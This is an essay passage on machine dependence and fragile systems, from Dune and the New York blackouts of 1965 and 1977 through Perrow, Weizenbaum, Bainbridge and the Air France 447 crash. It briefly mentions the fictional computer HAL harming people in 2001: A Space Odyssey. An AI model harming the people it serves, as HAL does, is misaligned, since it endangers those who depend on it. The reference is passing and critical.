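That makes *Dune* hard to classify as a story about either hostile machines or dependence. People have lost their freedom, as in *Colossus*, but the rulers are human and the computers have no aims. The machines did what their owners wanted, so malice, literal obedience and conflicting orders cannot explain the loss. Dependence made it possible, because people who no longer did their own thinking could not resist those who owned the thinking machines. In Forster's story, dependence harms everybody more or less equally, but in Herbert's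 it benefits the machines' owners.

The idea predates 1965 and appears in two of the stories in Ascher's survey. In "Sam Hall", a totalitarian government uses a computer to stay in power until the chief programmer starts a revolution by entering false records about an imaginary rebel. In "2066: Election Day", a computer chooses the American president by testing the candidates, and the few men who understand it well enough to fool it decide who wins. Samuel's defence of the machine applies to both stories and to *Dune*, since the intentions are entirely human, but that does not help the people being ruled.

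*Dune* is also one of the few works of the period in which people do switch the machines off and the author describes the consequences at length. Those consequences are mixed. Civilisation survives, and the old woman says that losing the machines forced human minds to develop. Schools train "Mentats" to do the calculating and analysis that computers used to do, so people regain the abilities they had lost, and in a stronger form. But they do not regain political freedom, and an emperor and a few noble houses rule the known worlds. Space travel relies on a drug from a single planet, because the navigators who steer the ships cannot work without it. Near the end of the novel, the hero gets his way by threatening to destroy the supply.

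## Blackouts and the predicted collapse of large systems, 1965 to 1984

On 9 November 1965, a few months after *Dune* came out, about 30 million people in the north-eastern United States and Ontario lost their electricity. Unlike the people in the novel, who give up their computers on purpose and have thousands of years to adjust, they had not chosen the loss. It involved no hostile machine, and investigators found no sabotage. The blackout became the standard example of fragility, and for the next two decades writers argued about whether engineers could prevent such failures or whether one would eventually bring down a whole society.

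### One relay and five lines

The blackout began at Sir Adam Beck No. 2, a hydroelectric plant on the Canadian side of the Niagara River. Five transmission lines carried power north from the plant towards Toronto. Each line had protective relays, which trigger a circuit breaker to disconnect the line when the flow of power exceeds a set level. The Federal Power Commission (1965), which President Lyndon Johnson ordered to investigate, traced the blackout to a backup relay on one of the five lines.

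That relay's setting was a response to an earlier accident. In 1956 a breaker on one of the lines failed to open during a fault, and the plant lost all its output. Ontario's power company later reviewed its backup protection, and in January 1963 it set the relay to operate at about 375 megawatts. The line could carry far more, but the relay had to be sensitive enough to detect faults a long way down the line. The setting did no harm in 1963 because the lines were lightly loaded. By November 1965 demand had grown and Ontario was importing extra American power, so the line was carrying 356 megawatts on average. The system's operators did not know about the 375-megawatt setting. At 5:16:11 p.m. an ordinary fluctuation raised the load to that level, and the relay disconnected the line.

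The five lines had together been carrying roughly 1,500 megawatts, or 300 each if they had shared the load equally. With one line gone, the other four would each have had to carry 375 megawatts, and with two gone, the remaining three would each have had to carry 500. The real shares were unequal, but the growing load on each remaining line explains why the other four disconnected within about two and a half seconds. This is a *cascading failure*, a breakdown in which each failed part overloads or disables the next. The relay worked as the engineers had set it, although some accounts, including Baruch College's *The Northeast Blackout*, blame a faulty relay.

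The power that could no longer flow north surged south into New York State, where the lines could not carry it and also disconnected. Within four seconds of the first relay operating, the affected network had broken into four isolated areas. The area around Niagara had far too much generation, while most of the rest had too little.

New York City kept its power for about twelve minutes and was dark by 5.28. Its power company, Consolidated Edison, had been importing electricity, but its connections now drained power from the city. The company had about 1,100 megawatts in reserve, but boilers take minutes to make more steam, and almost a third of the reserve was in one large generator that added only 110 megawatts. As demand outran supply, the frequency of the current fell. This slowed the pumps that the boilers needed, so supply fell further. The operator on duty could have cut off some districts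 to save the others, or cut the ties to neighbouring companies. But the industry's guidelines stressed staying connected, and nobody had specified when he should stop helping the neighbours.

The Commission concluded that the cascade had not been inevitable. Its best evidence was another hydroelectric plant, on the St Lawrence River, whose designers had considered what would happen if it lost its lines to Canada. When it lost them, five of its sixteen generators shut down automatically and the others kept supplying nearby factories and an air base. At Niagara, nobody had planned for losing all five lines at once. The Commission also argued that well-planned connections between companies make supply more reliable, because neighbours can help each other. That is true, but in this blackout the connections also spread the failure. President Johnson, in *Statement by the President in Response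 to Federal Power Commission Report*, asked the industry to make widespread failures "not only improbable but impossible."

The Italian engineer Roberto Vacca described the blackout's effects on other systems in *The Coming Dark Age* (1971). It stranded 600,000 people in New York's subways, and drivers could not refuel because petrol pumps ran on electricity. At some power stations, the pumps that oiled the bearings of the large generators ran on power from the network those generators supplied. When the network failed, the bearings seized, and Vacca reported that repairs took months. Forster had imagined almost the same problem in 1909, with a Mending Apparatus that could not repair itself.

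Yet people remembered the night fondly. *When the Lights Went Out* (Volner, 2010), a review of David Nye's history of American blackouts, quotes Nye's remark that "a party mood prevailed," with strangers striking up conversations and conga lines forming in the streets. In this account, people coped rather well with the failure.

### The looting of 1977

New York's next citywide blackout began on 13 July 1977. According to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's *The Con Edison Power Failure of July 13 and 14, 1977* (1978), lightning struck two major transmission lines north of the city at 8.37 p.m. and two more at 8.56. Equipment should have put the lines back into service automatically, but three of the four stayed disconnected, partly because of a loose lock nut and a bent contact. Con Edison's remaining links to its neighbours became overloaded. Its operators did not cut off enough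 customers to relieve them, even though the dispatcher for the state's power pool repeatedly told them to. The whole system shut down at 9.36, and more than eight million people were without power for 5 to 25 hours.

The operators in 1977 had almost an hour to act, compared with twelve minutes in 1965, and regulators concluded that Consolidated Edison "could and should have" prevented the shutdown. The company blamed an act of God. But the Village Voice's *Blackout 1977* (1977) reported that a crucial connection to New Jersey had been broken since the previous September, and that the company had not planned to repair it until May 1978.

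By then people were less interested in the cause than in what had happened during the blackout. Looters emptied more than 1,600 businesses, people set over 1,000 fires, and the police made more than 3,000 arrests, according to American Experience's *Charlie Durkin, Con Edison Operator*. The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Looting During New York Blackout* reported that week that the crowds in many places were too large for the police to stop. A *Wall Street Journal* headline, which Fifth Estate's *New York, New York* (1977) quotes, compared the two nights: "Amid All the Camaraderie is Much Looting this Time."

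Most of the estimated cost of the 1977 New York City blackout came from how people responded to it. In *Impact Assessment of the 1977 New York City Blackout*, a study for the Department of Energy, Corwin and Miles (1978) separated these indirect costs from direct costs, which follow from the lack of electricity itself. They put the total at over $350 million and regarded this as a lower bound. About $56 million of it was direct, such as spoiled food and lost business in banking. Looting and arson accounted for almost half of the total.

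Why the two nights differed so much is still debatable. Nye, as Volner quotes him, describes New York in 1977 as "poorly policed and nearly bankrupt", with high unemployment and in the middle of a hot spell. President Jimmy Carter suggested that the looters were hungry. History News Network cites an official estimate that almost 70 per cent of the city's black teenagers were unemployed, and says that the people arrested were much more likely to be unemployed than those arrested in the riots of the 1960s. According to a documentary described in WGBH's *When the Lights Went Out in New York* (2015), many of those who took nappies, toilet paper and food had never been in trouble with the law. The radical newspaper *Fifth Estate* was delighted, and saw proof of "the complete impotence of the state". The hour may also have mattered, since many shopkeepers were still behind their counters at 5.28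 p.m. in 1965, while most had presumably gone home by 9.36 p.m. in 1977.

On any of these explanations, the electrical fault alone does not determine how bad a blackout is. The 1977 blackout was much smaller than the one in 1965 but did far more damage to the city. Grid engineers could no longer fully describe the risk, because part of it depended on the state of the society that used the grid.

### Vacca's dark age

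Vacca's book came out in Italy in 1971 and in the United States in 1973, so he had only the first of these blackouts to work from. He thought the large technological systems of rich countries, such as power, transport, telephones and water supply, were outgrowing people's ability to control them. He expected these systems to grow beyond sustainable levels and then fall far below their existing ones. He used "dark age" to mean the period between the peak and the lowest point, which he expected to last about a century.

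Vacca's argument starts from congestion. Connecting each of 100,000 telephone subscribers directly to every other would take five billion lines, so engineers build networks on the assumption that only about a fifth of subscribers will call at the same time. Vacca estimated that the entire American telephone system would jam if 25 million people used it at once. Designers of other systems similarly accept poor service on perhaps one day a year. As population and demand grow, poor service becomes normal.

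Congested systems also depend on one another. People telephone when the post stops and travel when the telephones jam, so a failure in one system adds to the load on another. A shortage of railway wagons can leave power stations short of coal. Inefficient rubbish collection leads households to install waste grinders, which increase the demand for water.

Vacca thought it would take more than one breakdown to stop a great city. New York had recently survived several. Besides the blackout, part of its telephone network had failed in the autumn of 1969, and on 9 January 1970 the Penn Central railway, which served the city, cancelled 117 of its 413 trains and ran nearly all the others late. People coped because these breakdowns had happened separately. Vacca asked what would happen if they coincided in freezing weather.

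His answer is a chapter called "Death of the City of New York". Traffic jams on the roads and railways keep a shift of air traffic controllers from reaching work. A controller exhausted after nineteen hours on duty lets two airliners collide, and the wreckage breaks a high-voltage line. The load moves to other lines that are already full, and the grid fails from Illinois to Massachusetts. It is January and snowing. Abandoned cars block the snow ploughs and then the fire engines, while office workers light fires to keep warm. So many people try to telephone at once that no calls get through. Looting begins on the third day. Millions die of cold and hunger within two weeks, and then plague, spread by rats in the uncollected rubbish, kills half the survivors.

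Vacca thought similar collapses would follow in other rich countries and might kill about 450 million people, half the population of those countries. He considered an "impersonal, haphazard and unpremeditated" apocalypse more tragic than nuclear war. He expected the survivors to look for someone to blame, even though nobody would have planned it. Many Americans, he wrote, had believed that communists or anarchists caused the blackout of 1965.

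Vacca's book is mainly about fragility, but it also suggests that people who depend less on machines are more likely to survive. His typical New Yorker, John Doe, has a house full of electric appliances but only two candles and some canned frankfurters. His poorer neighbour, José Gutierrez, has never had a telephone and is used to having his electricity cut off, and when the two fight over bottled gas, José wins. Similarly, Vacca said that an Italian or Polish manager who bought a computer would not really believe in it and would keep the old manual system running alongside, while an American would trust the computer and have nothing to fall back on. He therefore expected the dark age to begin in the United States or Japan, and he put its start "some time between 1985 and 1995."

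Kirkus Reviews (1973) complained that Vacca attacked large systems instead of offering solid economic analysis. His account of how one day's failures might spread is better than this criticism suggests, and much of it is based on real failures. But he conceded that the coincidence his account required was extraordinarily improbable and replied only that it was not impossible, which falls far short of showing that it was imminent. He also gave little reason why help would not reach New York from places that still had power, or why a disaster there would be followed by others in Germany, Holland and Belgium about five years later.

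### Coincidence, cascade and common cause

Vacca's coincidence would be too rare to worry about if it depended on pure chance, which he did not assume. Suppose that a city relies on five services, that each fails on one day in 1,000, and that one failure does not make another more likely. The chance that any given pair fails on the same day is one in a million. There are ten possible pairs, so at least two services would fail together about once in 100,000 days, or roughly 270 years. All five would fail on the same day about once in 2.7 trillion years.

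But his systems were not independent. Suppose that one failure in ten brings down a second service, perhaps because people switch to it and overload it. Some service fails about every 200 days, so a double failure would happen about every 2,000 days, or five and a half years. The 1965 blackout cascaded in the same way, but between transmission lines rather than whole services.

The other danger is *common-cause failure*, in which several systems fail at once because they all rely on the same thing. If all five services need one power supply, and that supply fails on one day in 1,000, all five fail together about every 2.7 years. Sharing the supply makes simultaneous failure fairly regular when it would otherwise almost never happen, although each service may look as reliable as before to the people who run it. Shared software can also cause common-cause failures, as in July 2024, when one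 faulty security update crashed millions of computers around the world.

Backups help only if they do not share a weakness with the main supply or with each other. If each of the five services had its own generator, and each generator started nine times in ten, all five services would fail together only about once in 270,000 years. That figure holds only if the generators fail independently, and they may not if they all need fuel delivered by the same blocked road or if nobody has tested them. Corwin and Miles found that in 1977 New York's hospitals in particular had difficulty starting and running their emergency generators.

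Vacca was therefore right to worry about linked systems, although he described the trigger as a chance coincidence, which is the least likely way for the disaster to start. The arithmetic doesn't show how many people would die, and the evidence from 1977 is against him on that question. New York's lights, subways and public order failed together, and the looting began on the first night instead of the third. Yet the regulators recorded no direct loss of life, and the power was back in just over a day.

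### What Vacca took back

In 2000 Vacca republished his book online, after editing the text again and adding a "hindsight note" to each chapter. He wrote the notes a few months after the Year 2000 problem, in which computers were expected to misread the new date, had passed with little harm. He admitted that he had been wrong to predict that technological catastrophe would stop population growth and that the dark age would begin before the end of the millennium. He called his dates a "grievous mistake (for a futurist)", because they were too definite and too soon. He dismissed some of his other forecasts, such as Swedish officials governing New York and Moscow by the year 2000, as flights of fantasy.

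Vacca wrote of his predictions about telephones, "Mostly I got it wrong." He had expected congestion to ruin the service, but digital exchanges made it faster and cheaper, and he, like almost everyone else, had not foreseen mobile phones. His more general assumption was that demand would grow faster than engineers could add capacity, but telephone capacity grew faster than demand.

But he held that the risk remained, and he would have changed little in the chapter on the death of New York. He now worried most about software. A programming error had blocked telephone networks on the East Coast for hours and disturbed air traffic control, and very few experts understood the programs on which everything now depended. He also suspected that Europe had had no large blackouts because Europeans had made wiser choices about monitoring and control. Three years later, in August 2003, a cascading failure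 cut off electricity to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, and the next month Europe had a large blackout too, when another cascade cut off nearly all of Italy. In both cases most people had their electricity back within a day or two.

The revised claim is more cautious than the original, which predicted a dark age beginning by 1995, but it is also harder to test. It describes a continuing risk of gridlock with no date or probability, so any number of years without gridlock would be consistent with it.

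### Why Vacca did not fear computers

Vacca rejected the idea that computers might enslave people. He listed it among five popular beliefs about computers, and he blamed much of the confusion on Norbert Wiener, who had encouraged people to compare machines with brains. Vacca said that enthusiasts in the early 1950s had promised that within a few years computers would translate well, produce new theorems, become world chess champion and learn for themselves. Twenty years later, computers had done none of these things. He concluded that they could not yet do what a brain does, and that the gravest danger was that powerful people would abuse them, though he noted that the Nazis had oppressed people without computers.

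All four promises have since come true, at different speeds:

- *Chess.* On the last day of 1971, Vacca won $100 from the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, having bet ten years earlier that the champion would still be human. He offered to renew the bet, and was sure that people would stay ahead for several decades. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. "I goofed," Vacca wrote in 2000.
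- *Translation.* Vacca argued that a translator needs a picture of the world in order to resolve ambiguities, and in 2000 he still expected computers to fail at it for a long time. No single date marks the change. Google moved its translation service to neural networks in 2016, and in 2018 researchers at Microsoft reported matching professional translators on Chinese news. Other researchers soon found that readers who judged whole documents still preferred the human versions. By the mid-2020s, general-purpose language models were translating well enough for much professional work.
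- *New theorems.* Computers had only proved what people already knew, Vacca wrote, and he would be no more impressed by them than by spiritualists until somebody obtained the proof of Fermat's last theorem from Fermat's ghost. In 2000 he thought that computers still had no new theorems to their credit. He had missed one. In 1996 a program at Argonne National Laboratory had proved the Robbins conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since the 1930s. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture of 1859 about prime numbers, found with Anthropic's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean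 verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).
- *Learning.* Vacca doubted that it even made sense to say that a computer could find a good response its programmer had not foreseen. Samuel's checkers program had arguably done so before he wrote. In the early 1990s a program called TD-Gammon taught itself backgammon well enough to change how experts played some opening moves. In 2017 AlphaZero learned chess from the rules alone, by playing against itself, and beat one of the strongest existing programs.

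Vacca's reason for dismissing the fear of hostile machines therefore no longer holds, because it depended on what computers could not do. This does not show that the fear is justified, since a machine can translate and prove theorems without having any aim that conflicts with ours. His warning about powerful people does not depend on how clever the machines are. In his note of 2000, he also predicted that a computer many times more intelligent than a human being, if anyone built one, would suffer from neuroses or psychoses, which he thought would limit what it could do. He did not discuss whether such a computer might harm people, as HAL does in the 1968 film 2001: A Space Odyssey.

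### Farms, solar panels and smaller grids

The British broadcaster James Burke brought the blackout of 1965 to a large television audience in "The Trigger Effect" (1978), the first episode of his BBC series *Connections*. He traces the failure from the relay to the dark city, then asks viewers to imagine that the power never comes back. They would have to leave the city before the food ran out, find a farm that nobody else had taken, and know how to plough, and Burke asks at each step whether they could. He ties fragility to dependence more closely than Vacca had, because in his scenario the breakdown only starts the problem, and people then die because they lack the skills to survive. Burke offers no remedy, and going back to the land would feed only a small fraction of a modern population.

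The American energy analysts Amory and Hunter Lovins argued in *Brittle Power* (1982), which grew out of a study for the Pentagon, that the United States had built an energy system that a few accidents or saboteurs could cripple. They claimed that a handful of people could cut off three-quarters of the natural gas supply to the eastern states in one evening without leaving Louisiana. As a remedy, they recommended using less energy and getting it from many smaller, more varied sources close to users, so that a failure would stay local and do limited damage.

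The Lovinses wanted to remove the common causes in the arithmetic above. The St Lawrence plant supports their case, since it survived the 1965 blackout by separating from the grid and serving its neighbours. The Federal Power Commission had drawn nearly the opposite lesson from that blackout, that better-integrated networks were safer. Vacca came to agree, and in 2000 he rejected "small is beautiful" and called for more integration. The two positions can be reconciled, because a network can share power on ordinary days and still split into parts that work on their own in an emergency, if it is designed to do so.

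### Perrow's normal accidents and the reply

Vacca and the Lovinses were mostly concerned with size and concentration, while the American sociologist Charles Perrow was more interested in how the parts of a system affect each other. He began with the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A valve that should have closed stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room went out when the valve received the signal to close, so the operators believed it had closed. Another reading misled them into thinking the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply, and part of the core melted. Each fault was small, and the operators' actions made sense given what their instruments showed.

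In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Perrow explained such events by two properties of systems. *Interactive complexity* means parts can affect each other in ways nobody planned and operators cannot see or quickly understand. *Tight coupling* means there is little slack, so one step follows another quickly and nobody can pause the process or improvise a substitute. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so people there have time to sort out problems. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, and Perrow argued that such a system will eventually have an accident in which small failures combine. He called these accidents "normal" because they come from the nature of the system, not because they are frequent.

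Perrow had two further reasons for pessimism about prevention. Safety devices add parts, and therefore new ways for parts to interact. The backup relay at Niagara is an example, since engineers had modified it to make the system safer. He also argued that the complexity of these systems requires operators on the spot who are free to investigate and use their judgement, while their tight coupling requires strict central rules that everyone follows immediately. He thought no organisation could do both, and concluded that society should abandon nuclear power and nuclear weapons but tolerate and improve some less dangerous technologies.

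Perrow classed power grids as tightly coupled but relatively simple, so they fell outside his worst category. The official findings on both New York blackouts fit this classification. In each case, investigators could identify what had gone wrong, and they found that cutting off some customers in time would probably have prevented a citywide blackout.

The main reply came from a group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts. During the 1980s they studied organisations that ran dangerous systems with very few serious accidents, among them American aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a Californian power company. They called these *high-reliability organisations*. On a carrier, jets land about a minute apart on a short, crowded deck, and many of the crew are around twenty years old and will soon leave. Rochlin, La Porte and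 Roberts's 1987 article on carrier operations described constant training, several people checking the same thing, and a chain of command that changes with the situation. Senior officers make the decisions in quiet periods, but when the deck is busy, decisions pass to whoever knows most about the problem, and even a junior sailor can stop a landing.

This answers Perrow's contradiction, because the crew follow strict rules at some moments and use their own judgement at others. It is less convincing as a general refutation. The Berkeley group chose organisations that already had good records, and some years of good results would be expected even if Perrow were right, since the accidents he describes are rare. A navy can also practise all day, whereas a power company has to pay for idle equipment and for staff to rehearse emergencies that may never come.

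The New York blackouts give some support to the Berkeley view that organisation matters, and also show how hard it is to maintain the necessary habits. After the 1965 blackout, the Federal Power Commission pointed out that cutting off part of the load in time might have saved the city from the blackout. In 1977 operators at the same company, Consolidated Edison, had the authority, the equipment and almost an hour to do this, but did not act in time. The company then turned to automatic load shedding, which cuts off customers without waiting for an operator to decide.

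## Warnings about lost skill and judgement, 1962 to 2014

Automatic load shedding probably made New York's grid safer, but it left Con Edison's operators with even less practice at deciding when to cut customers off. Other writers had worried about this kind of trade-off since the early 1960s. They were less interested than Vacca or Perrow in breakdowns, and more interested in what happens to people's skill and judgement while the machines are working well.

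### The cost of going back

The American social scientist Donald Michael adapted the title of his report *Cybernation* (1962) from Wiener's "cybernetics" and used the word to mean automation and computers together. Much of the report concerns jobs. For instance, the Census Bureau used 4,100 statisticians for its tabulations in 1950 and needed only fifty in 1960.

Michael also explained why a society that disliked the results might be unable to go back. Firms adopt the machines one at a time, so any harm appears first in a few towns or trades. It also appears late, because firms usually stop hiring rather than sack people. By the time anyone traces the harm to its cause, he wrote, "the equipment will be in and operating." A firm that wanted to reverse course would have to pay to remove the machines and rebuild the old way of working, which it would be unlikely to do unless it knew its competitors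 were doing the same. Butler had suggested in 1863 that people could no longer destroy their machines. Michael reached much the same conclusion from ordinary business costs, without assuming that the machines were clever or that people had become lazy.

Michael also expected people's understanding to suffer. Governments would need computers to cope with the mass of data, and only people who knew the programs' assumptions would understand the results. He thought that even if a government opened all its data and programs to its opponents, most people could not judge between two rival programs. He believed computers were already distorting plans for surviving a nuclear attack, because planners concentrated on what a computer could process and neglected how the survivors would behave. He predicted that within twenty years most citizens would be "unable to understand the cybernated world in which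 they live". A small group, trained from childhood as intensively as ballerinas, would understand the computers.

Michael rejected a moratorium because much of science already relied on computers, so stopping one would stop the other. But he thought that people who found the new society pointless might eventually fight a war to destroy most of its advanced technology. Frank Herbert imagined a similar war in *Dune* three years later.

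On 22 March 1964, two years after Michael's report, the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution sent President Johnson a memorandum that made the economic part of this case more forcefully. The chemist Linus Pauling and 34 others signed it. The three revolutions were in cybernation, weapons and human rights, and the memorandum dealt mainly with the first. The committee argued that Americans received their incomes through jobs, that machines were taking those jobs, and that displaced workers therefore came to depend on "minimal and unrelated government measures" such as unemployment insurance.

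These workers depend directly on the state and only indirectly on machines. The Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution called for "the encouragement and planned expansion of cybernation", with an adequate income for everyone as a right. That would have relieved poverty but made people more dependent, since they would have needed both the machines and a government willing to share what the machines produced.

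The forecasts in both documents proved wrong. The committee expected no significant growth in private employment, but official unemployment, which it put at 5.5 per cent or more, fell below 4 per cent in 1966, partly because of a tax cut and the war in Vietnam. Michael expected that within two decades machines outside the laboratory would do original thinking as well as most people in middle-level jobs, but in 1982 they could not. His argument about going back does not depend on either date.

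### Programs that nobody understands

Robert Spinrad, head of the computer systems group at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State, sent a questionnaire to its scientific staff of more than 400 and reported the results in *The Computer and You* in December 1965. About half replied, and about two in three of them saw sloppy thinking as a continued danger of having a computer to hand. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because Spinrad began the question by stating that everyone had seen computers make a man's thinking sloppy, and then asked only whether people were outgrowing the problem. There was no box for anyone who doubted that it existed. When he asked which era of science they preferred aesthetically, some 40 per cent chose the computer era and only 20 per cent the one before it.

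The written comments are more useful. One chemist suspected that people who thought sloppily with computers would do so without them, and that the machines merely offered "massively greater opportunities for revealing it". A theoretical physicist, aged 27, worried instead that many people might add to a program over the years until its whole structure was "known to no one". A physicist could then publish a result from it although, in a sense, nobody knew exactly what the computer had calculated. This could happen even if every contributor had been careful with his own part, like the workers in "The Machine Stops".

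Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who had lost the chess bet to Vacca, turned this worry into a general argument in his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). In the 1960s he had written ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning people's statements into questions. He was disturbed that people confided in it and that some psychiatrists thought such programs might one day treat patients.

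He argues that many programmers add to a large program over the years, and that those who wrote the first parts leave. Eventually nobody can say what rules it follows to reach its results, but by then other departments have arranged their work around it. Removing it would wreck that work, so by introducing the program the organisation made a commitment it cannot reverse, even if nobody saw it that way at the time. People cannot correct the program because they do not understand it, and they can blame the computer for decisions that used to be theirs.

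Weizenbaum did not accept that the reliance had been necessary. Enthusiasts said that computers had arrived just in time to save banks and governments from being overwhelmed by paperwork. He replied that those institutions could have changed in other ways, and that computers had let them avoid doing so. His point about understanding is perhaps his weakest, because nobody fully understands a large company or a country's tax law, yet people still reform both, though slowly.

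The book appeared in Germany as *Die Macht der Computer und die Ohnmacht der Vernunft* ("the power of computers and the powerlessness of reason"). Sarasin (2022) cites a fifteenth printing from 2020.

### What McCarthy objected to

Weizenbaum also argued that people should keep some decisions for themselves, however clever machines became. Just Tech's summary of his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* explains that he distinguished between deciding, calculation that a programmer can ultimately write down, and choosing, which takes judgement. He thought computers would always lack the compassion and wisdom that important choices need. In the book, he called it a "monstrous obscenity" even to ask what a judge or a psychiatrist knows that we cannot tell a computer.

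The question had come from John McCarthy of Stanford, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence" and who wrote a hostile review of the book. He thought it used moral abuse in place of argument. He argued that no program could yet do psychiatry, and that if one ever could, people should weigh its benefits against its drawbacks. A reader's letter, *Book-review complaint* (1977), objected that the book severely criticised the reviewer's own work. Joshua Lederberg, a geneticist at Stanford, was kinder. In *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, he called the book a mixture of "well-reasoned analysis and passionate pleading".

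The two men had already argued over a draft of the review in April 1976. In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) said he saw no limit to how intelligent a computer might become. He objected that its intelligence would be alien, because no computer grows up as a person does. He rejected the suggestion that a machine therapist would be acceptable if it cured people, answering that lobotomy also "cures" certain disorders but harms the patient. He argued that patients who took their troubles to a machine would learn to see themselves as objects.

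In *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate*, McCarthy (1976) answered that an operation that destroys part of someone's personality doesn't cure them, so an ordinary test of safety and results would already rule it out. He doubted the argument about alien minds, since people who grow up deaf and blind have very different experiences and still come to understand others. He also worried about who would enforce the moral rule, and asked how "a poor AI graduate student" could be sure he wasn't guilty of obscene research.

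That last question is a good one, and Weizenbaum's book doesn't clearly answer it. But McCarthy proposed waiting for a working program before assessing its drawbacks, and Michael and Weizenbaum had both warned that by the time the drawbacks are visible, it may be too expensive to stop. Neither McCarthy nor Weizenbaum took up this objection. McCarthy's draft listed five main points of the book but left out its claim that incomprehensible programs become indispensable.

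### Disconnecting things on purpose

In *Autonomous Technology*, the political theorist Langdon Winner (1977) thanked Weizenbaum, a colleague at MIT, for comments on his drafts. Winner traced his interest in the subject to a speech at Berkeley in December 1964, in which a student urged his audience to put their bodies on the gears of the machine and make it stop. Winner came to see a contradiction in this, because people may need to resist institutions they are also quite fond of.

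One of Winner's main ideas is *reverse adaptation*, which means that people adjust their ends to suit the means they have. He argued that an organisation running a large system often looks for a mission that will use its equipment, encourages the public to want what it supplies, and influences the politicians who are supposed to regulate it. A space agency that has reached the Moon, for example, starts to look for another destination that requires large rockets. Michael had similarly feared that computers would tempt planners to invent "a society with goals that can be dealt with in the mass".

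Taking one's standards from a system is a deeper kind of dependence than losing a skill, and harder to prove. It also complicates the question of whether the system could be switched off. People who depend on it in this way will say that its loss would ruin them, but they may only be describing the habits it gave them. However, people's wants have always changed with what is available, and nobody seems to think less of a love of the piano because it could not exist before pianos did. Winner therefore needed a way to tell harmful adjustments from harmless ones.

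In his last chapter, Winner proposed an experiment in "epistemological Luddism", named after the English textile workers who broke machinery in the 1810s. People would temporarily disconnect a system, rather than smash it, to learn from its absence. He wanted to find out which habits and relationships had formed around a technology, which of them people would miss, and what they would do instead.

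New York had already lost power in two blackouts, and the results differed so much that a single trial is clearly not enough. A planned test can at least be small and reversible. Since about 2011, the film-streaming company Netflix has run a program that randomly shuts down some of its own servers to make sure that the service survives. This tests whether the system is fragile. To find out whether people have lost an ability, a company would have to make its staff work without the system, perhaps for weeks, and accept the resulting mistakes. People are least willing to disconnect the systems that most need such a test, such as a hospital's records or a city's water supply.

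### Bainbridge's ironies

In "Ironies of Automation" (*Automatica*, 1983), the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave the most exact account of how people lose skills when they rely on machines. She was writing about people who run chemical plants or fly aircraft.

She begins with designers who regard human operators as unreliable and try to remove them. The operators keep the tasks that were too difficult to automate and gain two new ones, watching the automatic system and taking over if it fails.

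Research on radar operators and others had shown that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Designers therefore add an alarm, but then someone has to notice when the alarm stops working. People also cannot easily check a computer's decisions. Designers install the computer because it is faster or more accurate than a person, yet they expect a person to tell whether it is right.

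Taking over from the machine is an even bigger problem. Manual skills fade without use, especially the feel for how much to adjust a control and when, so an experienced operator who has spent years watching a screen may no longer be good at controlling the process by hand. Knowledge also becomes harder to recall when people seldom use it. Operators need to know the current state of the process too. When they controlled plants by hand, they would arrive at least 15 minutes before a shift to learn it, but an emergency leaves no time for this. Because something unusual has usually gone wrong, the operator also needs more skill than normal, despite being out of practice.

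*Deskilling* is the usual word for losing an ability through lack of practice after a machine takes over the task. Bainbridge noticed that it can stay hidden for a generation, because the plant still benefits from the skills its first supervisors gained by running it by hand. Their successors will never acquire those skills.

Ascher had doubted in 1962 that leaving the final decision to a person was much of a safeguard, and Bainbridge showed why it might be a poor one. She suggested letting operators take control for a short time on every shift, or practise on simulators, although nobody can simulate a fault that nobody has thought of. She did not conclude that engineers should stop automating. Her final irony was that the most successful automatic systems, which hardly ever need a person, may require the most spending on training, a cost that managers who bought them to save on staff are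 unlikely to welcome.

### Four minutes over the Atlantic

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330, flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board, met ice crystals at 35,000 feet. The crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The aircraft had three sets of these as a precaution, but they all passed through the same ice, which made this a common-cause failure. Without reliable speeds the autopilot disconnected, and the flight-control computers switched to a mode without their usual protection against a stall. (A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle and loses much of its lift. The remedy is to lower the nose.)

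The captain had left the cockpit a few minutes earlier to rest. The co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. A warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. The speed readings had become valid again within about a minute of the disconnection, but neither co-pilot recognised the stall, nor did the captain when he returned. Flight 447 hit the sea a little under four and a half minutes after the autopilot had disconnected, killing everyone on board.

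Much of this closely matches Bainbridge's account. The automatic system handed control to the pilots at the hardest moment of the flight, at night and in turbulence, and they had a few seconds to work out what had happened. They had very little relevant practice, since airliner pilots by then flew by hand for perhaps three minutes on a typical flight, almost all of it near a runway. The French investigators reported in 2012 that neither co-pilot had received high-altitude training in manual flying or in the procedure for unreliable airspeed. They had little chance to learn on the job, because airliners normally cruise at that height on autopilot.

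Deskilling doesn't explain everything. When the measured speed fell very low, the computers rejected it as invalid and the stall warning stopped. At one point, when the pilot lowered the nose, the speed became valid and the warning started again, so the right action seemed to cause the alarm. The two control sticks moved independently, so neither co-pilot could feel what the other was doing. Other crews, presumably with about as little manual practice, had landed safely after similar probe failures.

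In a 2014 study of airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator, Stephen Casner and colleagues found that hand-flying skills were rusty but mostly intact. The pilots had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without the map display. This suggests that the loss of knowledge and of the mental picture, which Bainbridge described, may matter more than the fading of manual skill.

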